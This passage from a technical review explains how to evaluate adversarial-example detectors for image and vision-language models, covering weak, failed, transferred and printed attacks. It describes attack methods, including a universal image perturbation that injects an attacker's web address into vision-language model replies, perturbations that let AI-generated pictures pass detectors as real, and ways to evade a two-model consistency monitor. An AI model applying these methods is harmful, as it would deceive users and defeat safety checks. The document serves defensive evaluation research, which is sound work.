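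The same experiments compared simpler scores on Cityscapes. Pooled over all strengths, entropy had an AUROC of 92.2% for PGD, and feature squeezing had 98.2%. For the attack on car pixels, entropy scored 45.0%, which is worse than guessing, because the attacked pictures tended to have lower entropy than the clean ones. Feature squeezing scored 78.0% on this attack, but it ran the model three times, which tripled the computation.

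Pooled figures can hide poor detection of weak perturbations. The coded detector's pooled AUROC for Gaussian noise was 68.5%, but it ranged from 51.4% to 91.4% across the sweep. AUROC can also hide poor results at a usable threshold. For the vanishing attack on everyday photographs, the pooled AUROC was 70.6%, but at a 5% false positive rate the detector flagged only 1.7% of attacked pictures, a lower rate than for clean ones.

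### Weak attacks that succeed without detection

Weak perturbations can still have a large effect. In *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations in Multi-Task Perception*, Klingner, Ravi Kumar and colleagues (2022) reported that PGD at ε ≤ 4 (measured in the same way as in Görnhardt and colleagues) could fool their network to a large degree while their detector missed it. The detector compares edges in the input image with edges in the model's outputs, so it is not purely output-based.

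At a 5% false positive rate, the detector flagged the following shares of PGD attacks on two collections of street scenes:

| Collection | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 6% | 5% | 31% | 71% | 96% |
| Cityscapes | 10% | 37% | 85% | 100% | 100% |

On KITTI, the results at ε = 1 and ε = 2 are no better than flagging pictures at random. The test set had only 200 pictures, so the difference between 5% and 6% is two pictures. A detector based on top-class confidence also missed most of the weakest attacks. On Cityscapes, it caught 10% of fast gradient sign attacks at ε = 1, 22% at ε = 2, 50% at ε = 4 and 92% at ε = 8.

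Klingner and colleagues conclude that the network itself has to withstand perturbations up to a strength of about 4 to 8, and that the detector handles stronger ones. This works only if the network withstands the perturbations that are too weak for the detector to catch. An operator can check by looking for strengths at which attacks often succeed but the detector misses most of them.

Their results also show that detection depends heavily on the model and the detector. At ε = 1 on Cityscapes, their detector caught 9% of fast gradient sign attacks. The later coded detector had an AUROC of 90.9% at that strength, so it would catch about 60% at the same false positive rate if its scores followed the normal pattern above. The comparison is indirect because the two detectors protected different models, but one detector may catch a weak attack that another misses.

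Detectors that examine the input can also miss weak perturbations. In *ReLATE+*, Kocal, Gungor and colleagues (2025) tried to detect attacks on classifiers of sensor recordings, such as recordings of hand gestures and other body movements. Their detectors analyse the frequencies in the recordings and do not use the classifier's outputs. A Fourier transform describes the frequencies of a whole recording, while a wavelet transform also shows when they occur. The table gives average detection rates for the fast gradient sign method over six datasets.

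| Method | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wavelet | 44.0% | 92.7% | 99.3% |
| Fourier | 57.4% | 83.3% | 83.3% |

*ReLATE+* gives the weakest setting as 0.001 in its text but 0.01 in its tables. The wavelet method's 44.0% detection rate is still well above its false-alarm rate on clean recordings, which ranged from 0% to 12.2% across datasets. The Fourier method's higher detection rate at ε = 0.01 is less impressive, because that method flagged every clean recording in one of the six datasets. Kocal and colleagues attribute the plateau at 83.3%, or five-sixths, to the same dataset. The sweep does not separate attacks that fooled the classifier from attacks that failed, so it can't show whether the missed attacks were the harmless ones.

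### Richer outputs at a single strength

Reading more outputs can only raise the limit on detection, so one response is to collect more of them. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, did this with CLIP-style models, which measure how well a picture matches a piece of text. These models classify a picture by comparing it with prompts like "a photo of a ship". The detector compares the picture with 70 more prompts about animals, vehicles, food and other general subjects. It also checks how the responses change when the picture is slightly shifted, blurred or changed in contrast, and it uses some measurements of the model's internal representation of the picture. A small network turns the resulting 43 numbers into a suspicion score.

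Top-class confidence alone was an unreliable signal, with AUROC ranging from 58% to almost 100% across datasets, models and attacks. Detectors that used the full response profile scored between 91% and almost 100% when trained and tested on the same attack. However, confidence alone outperformed the profile for one model on Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, scoring 99.5% under the Carlini-Wagner attack compared with 91.7% for the profile.

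Checking stability under small changes helped most. In one test with PGD, adding this check to the basic prompt statistics raised the true positive rate from 74.1% to 88.3% at a 5% false positive rate. The full detector took about 29 milliseconds per image, compared with 6 when using confidence alone, because it runs the image model four times.

These experiments do not show how well the profile works against weak attacks. For PGD, Vashagh and Razavi-Far used only one strength per dataset, 0.04 or 0.03 (about ten or eight brightness steps). They also do not report results for failed attacks separately. A richer output makes it possible to detect smaller changes, but finding out how small would require testing a range of attack strengths.

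Class predictions alone can be a weak signal of an attack, even when attacks usually work. In *Fortify Machine Learning Production Systems*, Ciolino, Kalin and Noever (2021) trained a detector on the predictions of four image classifiers under six attacks at fixed strengths. The attacks cut the classifiers' average accuracy from about 70% or more to below 13%, but the detector's average precision was only about 66%. With equal numbers of clean and attacked images, guessing would give about 50%.

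### The Lipschitz-margin guarantee covers only successful attacks

In October 2026, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues proved in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* that a detector can be guaranteed to catch every successful attack up to a chosen strength, but the guarantee does not cover failed attacks.

A Lipschitz constant $L$ limits how far a model's outputs can move for a given change in the input. We write $x$ for the clean picture, $x'$ for the attacked copy and $q$ for the margin of whichever label the model chooses. We measure the perturbation by its length $\|\delta\|$, the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes.

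Suppose an attack changes the label from "panda" to "gibbon". Before the attack, the panda score is at least $q(x)$ above the gibbon score. Afterwards, the gibbon score is at least $q(x')$ above the panda score. The attack has therefore moved the gap between these two scores by at least $q(x) + q(x')$. The Lipschitz constant limits this movement to $\sqrt{2}\,L\,\|\delta\|$, so

$$q(x') \leq \sqrt{2}\,L\,\|\delta\| - q(x)$$

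A successful attack must use part of its perturbation to erase the original margin $q(x)$, and only the rest can build a margin for the wrong label. Since $q(x)$ is never negative, the new margin can't exceed $\sqrt{2}\,L$ times the maximum perturbation length. A detector that flags every input with a margin up to this cap must catch every successful attack within that length, whatever method produced it.

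The inequality does not apply to a failed attack, because a failed attack does not have to reverse the gap between two labels. In the linear example, the cap for a perturbation as long as the one at 1/255 is 0.60, but the failed attack leaves a margin of 1.40 and goes undetected. Zhang and colleagues define a certified detector by its response to perturbations that change the label, and their true positive rate counts only those perturbations, so neither the guarantee nor the rate is evidence about failed attacks.

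The guarantee leads to false alarms. For perturbations the same length as the one at 8/255, the cap in the linear example is 4.82, so the detector catches the successful attack, whose margin is 2.82, but also flags the clean picture, whose margin is 2.

For ordinary networks, the known bounds on Lipschitz constants are too loose to be useful, so practical detectors estimate a local value by perturbing the input image and measuring how quickly its margin falls. The guarantee holds only for inputs where this estimate is high enough. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, these detectors rejected every successful attack within the limit on an ordinary network, but only 62–82% of the attacks were both rejected and formally certified.

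False positive rates varied widely. On ImageNet photographs, one detector caught all successful attacks with a perturbation length of up to 0.1 while rejecting 3.6% of clean pictures. A perturbation of that length, spread evenly over about 150,000 pixel values, changes each value by less than a tenth of a brightness step. On CIFAR-10 with a limit of 0.5, or about 2.3 brightness steps per value, one detector rejected 93.6% of clean pictures. Training the classifier on attacked pictures reduced this to 32.2%, and the detector still caught at least 99% of successful attacks.

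For a given model, a weaker successful attack has to end closer to the border between two labels, so its margin makes it easier to detect. The undetected PGD attacks of Klingner and colleagues are consistent with this. If a small perturbation can change a network's scores a lot, the upper limit on an attack's margin is high even for weak attacks, and many clean inputs have margins below that limit.

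### A test procedure

A sweep should start at zero strength and keep successes and failures apart throughout.

1. Select pictures that the model labels correctly, and confirm that its clean accuracy is normal. Ciolino and colleagues found that none of their attacks affected a fifth classifier, ResNet50. The cause was a software error in preparing the pictures, which had already cut its clean accuracy to 0.33%.
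2. Set the detector's threshold on separate clean pictures, for example at a 1% false positive rate, and keep it fixed. Choosing a new threshold for each strength would assume that the defender knows the strength in advance.
3. Run the unchanged pictures through the whole attack and saving process with ε = 0. The detector should flag them at about its usual false positive rate. If it flags more, it may be reacting to a side effect such as a new file format.
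4. Attack the same pictures at rising strengths, such as 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 brightness steps, adding more points where the success rate climbs quickly. State whether ε is a per-pixel limit, a root-mean-square change or a total length. Adjust the step size of the attack to each strength, so that poor settings do not pass for robustness.
5. Repeat the sweep with random noise of the same root-mean-square size, to see whether the detector reacts to attacks or to any change.
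6. At every strength, record the four counts of flagged and missed successes and failures.
7. Plot the attack success rate, the detection rate for successes, the detection rate for failures and the undetected rate on one chart, with ε along the bottom.

The linear model shows why the curves have to be separate. Suppose the clean margins of many pictures are spread evenly between 0 and 10, and a detector flags every input whose margin for the chosen label is below 0.5. Its false positive rate is 5%. A fully aligned attack then gives these results:

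| ε | Attacks that succeed | Successes flagged | Failures flagged | All attempts flagged | Undetected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | – | 5% | 5% | 0% |
| 1/255 | 6% | 83% | 5% | 10% | 1% |
| 2/255 | 12% | 42% | 6% | 10% | 7% |
| 4/255 | 24% | 21% | 7% | 10% | 19% |
| 8/255 | 48% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 43% |

As perturbation strength increases from 1/255, the detection rate for all attempts stays at 10%, but the rate for successes falls from 83% to 10% and the undetected rate rises from 1% to 43%. A test at 1/255 that counted only successes would make the detector look good, even though it flags failures hardly more often than clean pictures.

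The evaluator should compare each failed attack with its own clean original as well as with the overall false positive rate of 5%. Attacks tend to fail on pictures that already had wide margins, and a detector rarely flags such pictures when they are clean. At ε = 8/255, every picture on which the attack fails had a clean margin above 4.8, so the detector would have flagged none of them before the attack, but it flags 10% of them afterward.

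With 200 pictures, the sweep in this example would yield only about 12 successful attacks at its weakest setting (ε = 1/255) and about seven failures at its strongest (16/255). Detection rates based on so few cases can change greatly from one test to the next, so the chart should show the number of cases behind every point.

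## Test mismatched and physically transformed perturbations

Testers can produce failed attacks by lowering ε, but attacks can also fail at full strength. The perturbation may have been made for a different image or model, or printing, photography or compression may have altered it before it reached the model. Deployed detectors will probably encounter many such failures, since attackers often have to work with a substitute model and can rarely control what happens to a file after they upload it.

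### Why a perturbation can keep its size but lose its effect

In the linear example of the previous section, the clean picture has a margin of 2, and a fully aligned perturbation at ε = 8/255 lowers it by 4.82. A pixel change with the wrong sign raises the margin by as much as one with the right sign lowers it, so the two cancel out. If a share $a$ of the signs is right, the margin falls by

$$4.82 \times (2a - 1)$$

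In every row of the following table, the perturbation changes each pixel value by 8/255.

| Share of signs that are right | Fall in margin | Margin left | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.82 | −2.82 | Wrong |
| 80% | 2.89 | −0.89 | Wrong |
| 71% | 2.02 | −0.02 | Wrong |
| 70% | 1.93 | 0.07 | Correct |
| 60% | 0.96 | 1.04 | Correct |
| 50% | 0 | 2.00 | Correct |

The label flips only if about 71% of the signs are right. About 50% of random signs are right, give or take one percentage point, so random noise of this size typically shifts the margin by only 0.09.

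The effect therefore depends on the direction of the perturbation as well as its size. For a linear model with weights $w$, a perturbation $\delta$ lowers the margin by

$$\|w\|\,\|\delta\|\cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the perturbation and the most damaging direction. In the table, $\cos\theta$ equals $2a - 1$, and the label flips when the angle is below about 65 degrees.

For a neural network, the gradient of the margin takes the place of $w$, and the formula holds approximately for small perturbations. The gradient changes from picture to picture, and two networks usually have different gradients for the same picture, so a perturbation can lose its alignment when moved to another picture or model. In the linear model, the weights are the same for every picture, so a new picture changes only the margin that the perturbation has to overcome.

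Shifting the attacked image sideways by one pixel can also break the alignment between the perturbation and the weights. In the linear example, if neighbouring weights have unrelated signs, about half of the pixel changes then have the wrong sign and the attack's effect nearly disappears, even though almost every pixel is still changed by 8/255.

### Build a grid of perturbations, pictures and models

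To test mismatched perturbations, the evaluator computes each perturbation for one picture and one model, then tries it on other pictures and models. The picture and the model can each be the original or a different one, which gives four kinds of test.

| | Model the perturbation targets | Another model |
|---|---|---|
| **Picture the perturbation targets** | Matched attack | Transfer between models |
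| **Another picture** | Transfer between pictures | Both mismatched |

An attacker computes a universal perturbation over many inputs so that it works on new ones. The evaluator should give it separate rows in the grid and test it on images that were not used to compute it.

The full grid grows quickly. With 100 pictures and five models there are 500 perturbations, and testing each on every picture and model takes 250,000 runs. Testing each perturbation on just its own picture and five randomly chosen others, still on all five models, cuts this to 15,000.

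Every picture also needs three controls: a clean copy, a copy with random noise of the same size, and a copy with the perturbation's pixel changes shuffled. Shuffling keeps the size of the changes but destroys their alignment. The evaluator should measure the perturbation again after adding it, because pixel values must stay between 0 and 255, and a very dark or very bright picture may lose part of it.

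Lindqvist (2021) filled in part of such a grid for three ImageNet classifiers in *Delving into the pixels of adversarial samples*. The table shows how often perturbations that fooled one model also fooled another. The perturbations came from the Carlini-Wagner attack at its lowest confidence setting, which makes the smallest changes.

| Perturbation made for | InceptionV3 errs | VGG19 errs | ResNet50 errs |
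|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 100% | 17% | 12% |
| VGG19 | 6% | 100% | 11% |
| ResNet50 | 9% | 17% | 100% |

Between 83% and 94% of these attacks failed on a model with a different architecture. The perturbations may have caused even fewer errors than the table suggests, because the success rates include pictures that the second model would have mislabelled anyway. The same attack transferred far more often between Steinberg and Munro's models, which all shared one architecture, though their settings also made transfer more likely.

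Some other attacks in Lindqvist's grid transferred almost every time because they turned the photographs into noise or nearly blank images. One used ε = 8 on a model whose pixel values run from −1 to 1. Evaluators should therefore look at the perturbed images when the transfer rate is high.

Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, recommend making perturbations on at least one model that resembles the target and at least one that does not. They measure resemblance with centred kernel alignment, a score from 0 to 1 that compares the internal activity of two networks on the same inputs. For common image networks, they suggest treating 0.55 and above as similar and 0.35 and below as dissimilar. They report no experiments testing this proposal, so the thresholds are only a starting point.

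### A failed injection can still disturb the output

Whether a universal perturbation has failed depends on what the attacker wanted. Liu and Lao (2026), in *VisInject*, tested such perturbations on models that answer questions about pictures. The attacker wants the answer to contain a chosen phrase, such as "visit www.example.com", whatever the picture shows and whatever the user asks. The test ran as follows:

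1. Choose one of seven phrases and a group of two, three or four models.
2. Optimise an image until it pushes all the models in the group towards the phrase, drawing one of 60 harmless questions at random for each of 2,000 steps.
3. Use a ready-made network to turn this image into faint noise, with no pixel value changing by more than 16/255.
4. Add the same noise to each of seven pictures, which include photographs, screenshots and a scanned bill.
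5. Ask every model in the group 15 questions about the clean picture and the altered one, and compare the two replies.

This produced 6,615 pairs of replies. A reply counted as disturbed if its text was less than 85% similar to the reply for the clean picture. A language model also judged whether the content had changed substantially and whether the reply contained anything related to the attacker's phrase.

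| Model | Pairs | Disturbed text | Substantially changed content | Any injected content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 2,205 | 100% | 79.2% | 0.907% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 735 | 100% | 56.2% | 0.952% |
| DeepSeek-VL-1.3B | 1,470 | 98.6% | 63.0% | 1.565% |
| BLIP-2-OPT-2.7B | 2,205 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All | 6,615 | 66.4% | 46.6% | 0.756% |

Only 50 replies contained any of the attacker's content, and two of those contained the phrase itself or something very close. In one of the two, the model described a screenshot of Python code as a web browser and gave the attacker's web address. In one weaker case, the attacker's phrase asked for a card number, and the model mentioned an "account number" when describing a shipping bill.

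More than 99% of these attempts failed by the attacker's standard. But many of them stopped the model from describing the picture properly, which counts as success under the definition used here. An evaluation should report results under both standards. If it counts only injected phrases, it will label badly disturbed replies as "failed", and a detector that is reacting to wrong answers may look good at finding failed attacks.

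The text-similarity score overstates how much the replies were disturbed. For Qwen2-VL-2B it flagged every pair, but the judge found a substantial change in only 56.2%, which means many replies had changed mainly in wording. Adding random noise of the same size as the perturbation to the pictures would show how much rewording any small change to a picture causes.

The overall figure of 66.4% also does not represent any of the four models, because three changed their replies almost every time and BLIP-2 never did, even though it was one of the models used to make every perturbation. Liu and Lao suggest that the network that produced the noise may have lost the part aimed at BLIP-2, that BLIP-2 may have removed the noise by shrinking and compressing the picture, or that the optimiser may have favoured the other models. They did not run the experiment that could separate these explanations.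 An exact zero can also come from a software fault, as with the ResNet50 classifier that Ciolino and colleagues tested. Checking whether a much stronger perturbation changes the replies would help rule this out.

If the zero is genuine, a detector that reads only BLIP-2's replies cannot find the perturbations in any of the 147 altered pictures. The other models' replies did change, but the defender has no clean replies to compare them with.

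Liu and Lao also uploaded the altered code screenshot to GPT-4o, which they had not used to make the perturbation. GPT-4o read the Python code correctly and did not give the web address, so the attack failed, but the reply still hinted at the alteration by mentioning "distortion / artifacts" in the image. They ran only one trial and kept no transcript.

### Compare two models that see the same picture

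A perturbation that works on one model may work poorly on another, so a defender can run two models on the same image and treat disagreement about its contents as a possible sign of an attack. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, tested this idea on street scenes from BDD100K. They used an object detector, which draws a labelled box around each object, and an instance segmentation model, which labels each object and marks its exact outline.

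A box and an outline count as a match if they have the same label and overlap sufficiently, for example by 50%. The overlap is the area they share divided by the total area they cover. Let $M$ be the number of matches, $N_{det}$ the number of objects that the detector reports and $N_{seg}$ the number that the segmentation model reports. The consistency score is the harmonic mean of $M/N_{det}$ and $M/N_{seg}$, which simplifies to

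$$C = \frac{2M}{N_{det} + N_{seg}}$$

If the object detector predicts ten objects, the other model predicts eight, and seven match, $C$ is 14/18, or 0.78. If an attack makes the object detector predict 40 objects, of which two match, $C$ falls to 4/48, or 0.08. The defender raises an alarm when $C$ is below a threshold.

Chen and colleagues attacked each of six object detectors and five segmentation models with PGD at ε = 16/255 on 1,000 images, then ran every attacked image through all 11 models. The table shows some of the results as mean average precision, a score out of 100 for how well a model finds and labels objects.

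| Perturbation made for | Faster R-CNN (detector, ResNet-50) | Mask R-CNN (segmentation, ResNet-50) | Mask2Former (segmentation, Swin) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean pictures) | 30.2 | 19.8 | 21.0 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.18 | 1.5 | 9.4 |
| Mask R-CNN | 8.8 | 0.01 | 9.7 |
| Mask2Former | 24.7 | 13.4 | 2.8 |

ResNet-50 and Swin are backbones, the parts of a network that extract features from the picture. Attacks transferred well between models with the same backbone, even when the models did different tasks, but less well between models with different backbones.

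Chen and colleagues found that transfer did not weaken the signal, even though two models fooled by the same attack could agree on the wrong answer. Pairs with similar backbones and architectures reached an AUROC of 99.9%, while some dissimilar pairs scored lower, though every pair stayed above 85%. The attack fooled both models in a similar pair, but they reported different numbers of false objects, with different labels and sizes. For example, the attack on Faster R-CNN made it report many more nonexistent riders and motorcycles than Mask R-CNN did.

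Similar models also agree more on clean pictures, which makes disagreement easier to notice. Mask2Former detected many false objects even without an attack, which lowered the baseline consistency score when it was paired with other models.

This advice may not carry over to classifiers that give each picture a single label, because two fooled classifiers can easily choose the same wrong label. Monteiro, Albuquerque and colleagues (2018), in *Generalizable Adversarial Examples Detection Based on Bi-model Decision Mismatch*, argued for using two classifiers with very different structures. They trained a detector on the class probabilities from both, and it separated attacked from clean pictures with over 90% accuracy. They used only one pair of classifiers for each dataset, so their results do not show whether two classifiers with similar structures would have done worse.

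Neither experiment is good evidence about failed attacks. Monteiro and colleagues raised the strength of each attack until the chosen model made a mistake. If it never did, they put the clean picture into the data instead, labelled as clean. Chen and colleagues kept every attacked picture, but at ε = 16/255 the attack nearly always did great damage to its target. At lower strengths, the same attack on Faster R-CNN did much less:

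| ε | Faster R-CNN | Mask R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.2 | 19.8 |
| 1/255 | 28.4 | 18.9 |
| 2/255 | 25.4 | 17.0 |
| 4/255 | 18.7 | 13.4 |
| 8/255 | 4.2 | 6.2 |
| 16/255 | 0.18 | 1.5 |

Chen and colleagues report that detection got worse as perturbations became weaker, because the two models disagreed less. If a perturbation is mismatched to both models, both will output roughly the correct objects, and there will be little disagreement to detect.

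An attacker who knows about the consistency check can attack both models at once and push their outputs towards agreement. For one pair of models, the average consistency score was 0.91 on clean pictures and 0.10 when the attack targeted only the object detector. Attacking both models raised it to 0.34, and adding the push towards agreement raised it to 0.52. Both models still performed very badly under this last attack. The push towards agreement weakened the signal, but the AUROC was still 95% with the heaviest weight on agreement that Chen and colleagues describe.

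The researchers also tested the check outdoors, using a stop sign printed with a pattern designed to fool the object detector. They drove a test car with a front camera towards the sign from 50 metres away. The object detector missed the sign at 25 and 20 metres, while the segmentation model still detected it. The consistency check detected the disagreement and logged an alert but did not send it to the driving system. One demonstration with one printed sign can't establish a detection rate or false positive rate, but it shows that a printed attack can fool one model at some distances during an approach while leaving another unaffected.

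### Measure how often a transformation spoils an attack

The destruction rate is the share of working adversarial images that stop working after a given transformation. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, introduced it to study printed pictures. Let $x_k$ be a clean picture, $x'_k$ its attacked copy, $y_k$ the correct label, $f$ the classifier and $T$ the transformation. Then

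$$d = \frac{\sum_k \mathbb{1}\big[f(x_k) = y_k,\ f(x'_k) \neq y_k,\ f(T(x'_k)) = y_k\big]}{\sum_k \mathbb{1}\big[f(x_k) = y_k,\ f(x'_k) \neq y_k\big]}$$

Suppose a classifier labels 80 of 100 clean pictures correctly, and an attack fools it on 50 of those 80. If someone prints and photographs the 50 attacked pictures and the classifier then labels 20 of them correctly, the destruction rate is 40%. The rate excludes attacks that failed before the transformation.

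Kurakin and colleagues printed clean and attacked pictures side by side on an office printer and photographed the sheets with a phone, without carefully controlling the light or angle. A program then straightened and cropped the photographs and passed them to the Inception v3 classifier. They used three attacks: the fast gradient sign method, its multi-step version, and a multi-step attack that targets the label with the lowest predicted probability. The table shows destruction rates, with ε in brightness steps out of 255.

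| Attack | Pictures | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | Random | 61.1% | 46.7% | 33.3% | 12.5% |
| Multi-step | Random | 71.7% | 52.4% | 52.1% | 40.4% |
| Least likely label | Random | 82.1% | 90.3% | 86.3% | 72.2% |
| Fast gradient sign | Selected | 49.5% | 32.4% | 14.6% | 5.1% |
| Multi-step | Selected | 80.8% | 77.5% | 64.7% | 60.0% |
| Least likely label | Selected | 93.1% | 91.9% | 88.9% | 87.5% |

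Each setting used 102 pictures. For the selected pictures, the attack had fooled the model with at least 80% confidence before printing. Weaker perturbations were mostly easier to destroy. Multi-step attacks, which are usually stronger on a computer, were more fragile once printed, which Kurakin and colleagues attribute to their reliance on subtle combinations of pixel values. Selecting the most confident digital successes made these attacks even less likely to survive.

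A destruction rate needs a control, because printing and photographing pictures also makes the classifier mislabel some clean ones. In the weakest least-likely-label test, the classifier correctly labelled 92.2% of the selected clean pictures after they were printed and photographed, and the destruction rate was 93.1%. The classifier therefore mislabelled photographed attacks no more often than photographed clean pictures. In the strongest fast gradient sign test, it correctly labelled 81.8% of the photographed clean pictures, but the destruction rate was only 5.1%, so most of that attack's effect survived.

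Kurakin and colleagues also tested simpler transformations on 1,000 pictures at ε = 16. Changing the brightness or contrast destroyed fewer than 5% of the fast gradient sign and multi-step attacks, and fewer than 20% of the least-likely-label attacks. Blur, noise and JPEG compression destroyed more, up to 80–90% for the two multi-step methods. The linear example suggests this is because a change in contrast scales the whole perturbation without changing its signs, while blur averages neighbouring changes that may have opposite signs.

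JPEG compression describes small blocks of a picture as sums of wave patterns and rounds the strength of each pattern. *Protecting JPEG Images Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) explains that adversarial perturbations often consist of faint, fine detail, which this rounding tends to remove. Suppose compression rounds to the nearest multiple of 10. If an attack changes a pattern's strength from 20 to 23, compression restores it to 20, but if the attack changes it to 27, compression moves it further from the original, to 30.

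Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016), in *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, measured the probability a classifier gave to its original label. The probability averaged about 0.6 for clean images and fell below 0.15 under the fast gradient sign method at ε = 1/255. JPG compression raised it to just over 0.4, but hardly helped at 5/255 and 10/255. A website that compresses every upload may therefore turn many weak attacks into failed ones before they reach a detector.

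Dziugaite and colleagues also shuffled the pixel changes that compression had made and added them to the attacked pictures. Shuffling kept the changes exactly as large, but the probability of the original label fell even lower than under the attack alone. So the direction of the change matters for undoing an attack, as it does for making one.

### Recent tests of printed patches and compressed pictures

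An adversarial patch is a printed pattern that changes a small part of the scene a great deal, so ε is not a useful measure of it. In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) attached printed patches to seven objects, including road signs, a laptop and a book, and took about 300 pictures of each from different positions. The table shows how often the classifier gave the particular wrong label the attacker wanted.

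| Distance | Angle below 15° | 15–45° | Above 45° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 metre | 62.57% | 30.22% | 0.19% |
| 1–3 metres | 60.71% | 48.96% | 66.89% |
| Over 3 metres | 24.70% | 20.24% | – |

The patches achieved their goal in 45.26% of all the pictures, and some of the failures may still have caused a different wrong label. These are success rates for pictures of a finished patch, so they are not directly comparable with destruction rates. They also don't follow a simple rule, since steep angles made the patches almost useless at close range but not at one to three metres.

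Digital simulation can be badly wrong about which attempts fail. When Yuan and Zhang warped a patch on a computer and pasted it onto a picture, the predicted success rate for close views at steep angles was 59.85%, but printed patches succeeded only 0.19% of the time. Their own method, which places the patch in a three-dimensional reconstruction of the scene, predicted 0% for those views and 45.96% overall, very close to the real rates. Beyond three metres it was much less accurate, predicting 42.17% for views close to head-on when the real rate was 24.70%.

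Attackers can prepare for changes of view by optimising the patch over many random rotations, sizes and perspectives. In the reconstructed scenes, patches made without this preparation hardly ever worked from other views, and preparing them only for blur, noise and compression helped very little. An evaluator should include patches with and without geometric preparation, because those without it will produce most of the failures.

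Compression does not reliably spoil an attack either. In *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026) attacked tools that tell AI-generated pictures from real photographs. These tools run a picture through the part of an image generator that compresses and redraws pictures. A small error in the redrawn copy suggests that the picture is AI-generated, because real photographs usually come back with larger errors. The attack perturbs an AI-generated picture so that the error grows and the picture passes as real.

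At ε = 3/255 or 4/255, the attack typically lowered the tools' AUROC to 50% or below. Light JPEG compression (quality 90) improved their performance slightly because it damaged the perturbation. Stronger compression cancelled this benefit by making the tools less accurate. Most attacked pictures still passed as real after compression or blurring. An evaluator should therefore try several compression levels and compare attacked pictures with clean ones at the same level.

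### Can a detector find the perturbation after the attack has failed?

Giving an attacked image to a different model doesn't change its pixels, so a detector that examines only the image will assign it the same suspicion score whether or not the attack works.

Lindqvist describes one such check, which tests whether a picture has any pixels close to the darkest or brightest possible value. Most photographs do. In Lindqvist's experiments, PGD and the fast gradient sign method moved all pixel values away from these limits by ε, so a picture with no values near them was suspicious. Gradient attacks normally darken some pixels and brighten others, so this pattern probably came from the attack software's settings, and the check may miss attacks made with other settings.

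Printing, blurring and compression can weaken both an attack and the evidence of it, but the linear example shows that the attack can fail while evidence remains. Suppose neighbouring weights have unrelated signs, and blurring replaces each pixel value with the average of a 3 × 3 square. The typical size of the perturbation falls to a third, from 8/255 to about 2.7/255. Its effect on the margin falls to a ninth, from 4.82 to about 0.54, because only the centre pixel's perturbation in each square was chosen to match the weight at that position. If the blurred clean picture keeps its margin of 2, the attack fails, but the perturbation is still a third of its original size. Real networks have more regular gradients, so these proportions will differ.

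Blurring could also remove the fine noise a detector looks for, yet leave a coarser part of the perturbation that still fools the model. *Printing and Scanning Attack for Image Counter Forensics* (2020) treats printing and scanning as a way to defeat software that looks for signs of image editing. It also notes that JPEG compression and resizing may resemble printing and scanning. A printed picture may therefore show signs of processing even if nobody has attacked it.

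Existing experiments do not give a detection rate for attacks that printing, photographing or compression has spoiled. Kurakin and colleagues, Yuan and Zhang, and Dziugaite and colleagues measured whether transformed attacks still worked, but not whether a detector could recognise the ones that had stopped working. The alert in Chen and colleagues' stop-sign test came from an attack that was fooling one of the models.

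Demchenko and colleagues come closer with a second suspicion score, based on how well an image generator can remove noise from its internal version of the picture. For weak perturbations, this score was hardly better than guessing at telling AI-generated pictures from real photographs. As the perturbation grew, this score improved while the tool's main score got worse. It improved much more for one of their two attacks than for the other. They tested this score and compression separately, so it is unknown whether the signal would survive compression.

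An evaluator can measure this directly by extending the method of Kurakin and colleagues:

1. Take pairs of clean and attacked pictures, and add a copy of each clean picture with random noise of the same size.
2. Put all three versions through the same transformation. For a printing test, place them on the same sheet and photograph them together.
3. Set the detector's threshold on separate clean pictures that have gone through the same transformation. Otherwise, the detector may simply learn to recognise printing or compression.
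4. Among the attacks that worked before the transformation, separate those that still work from those that no longer do. Keep the attacks that had already failed in a third group.
5. Report the detection rate for each group, next to the false positive rate on the transformed clean versions of the same pictures.
6. Repeat the test at several strengths of blur or compression, and at several distances and angles for printed objects.

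If the detector flags 30% of the spoiled attacks and 5% of their clean counterparts, some evidence of the attack remains. If it flags 5% of both, it cannot tell them apart, although another detector might. The rate for the random-noise copies shows whether the detector is only reacting to noise in general.

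## Add detectors that examine the input or the model's internal activity

A failed attack can leave traces in the image and in the model's internal activity. A detector can find them by learning the texture of adversarial noise, by estimating the noise and subtracting it, or by checking whether the activity in different layers is consistent. None of these methods requires the model to make an error.

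### Learn the texture of the noise

In *Detecting Adversarial Faces Using Only Real Face Self-Perturbations*, Wang, Xian and colleagues (2023) built a detector for attacks on face photographs without training it on any attacks. They reasoned that gradient attacks leave similar noise because they all build it from gradients. To check this, they trained a separate network on fast gradient sign attacks and tested it on others, all at ε = 5/255. It detected 99.9% of PGD attacks and 49.2% of attacks by TIM, which smooths the gradient and so produces blotchier noise. It detected none of the attacks by AdvMakeup, which uses a generative network to paint make-up onto the face.

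A detector for all of these attacks therefore needs examples of several textures, and Wang and colleagues made the examples artificially:

1. Leave half of the real photographs unchanged and alter the other half.
2. To imitate gradient attacks, shift single points in random directions by up to 5/255, or shift small blocks of neighbouring points together.
3. To imitate attacks by generative networks, add small patches of graded colour around the eyes, nose and mouth.
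4. Train a network to tell altered photographs from unaltered ones. The network scores each cell of a 7 × 7 grid and uses the most suspicious cell, because an average over the whole face would dilute a small local trace.
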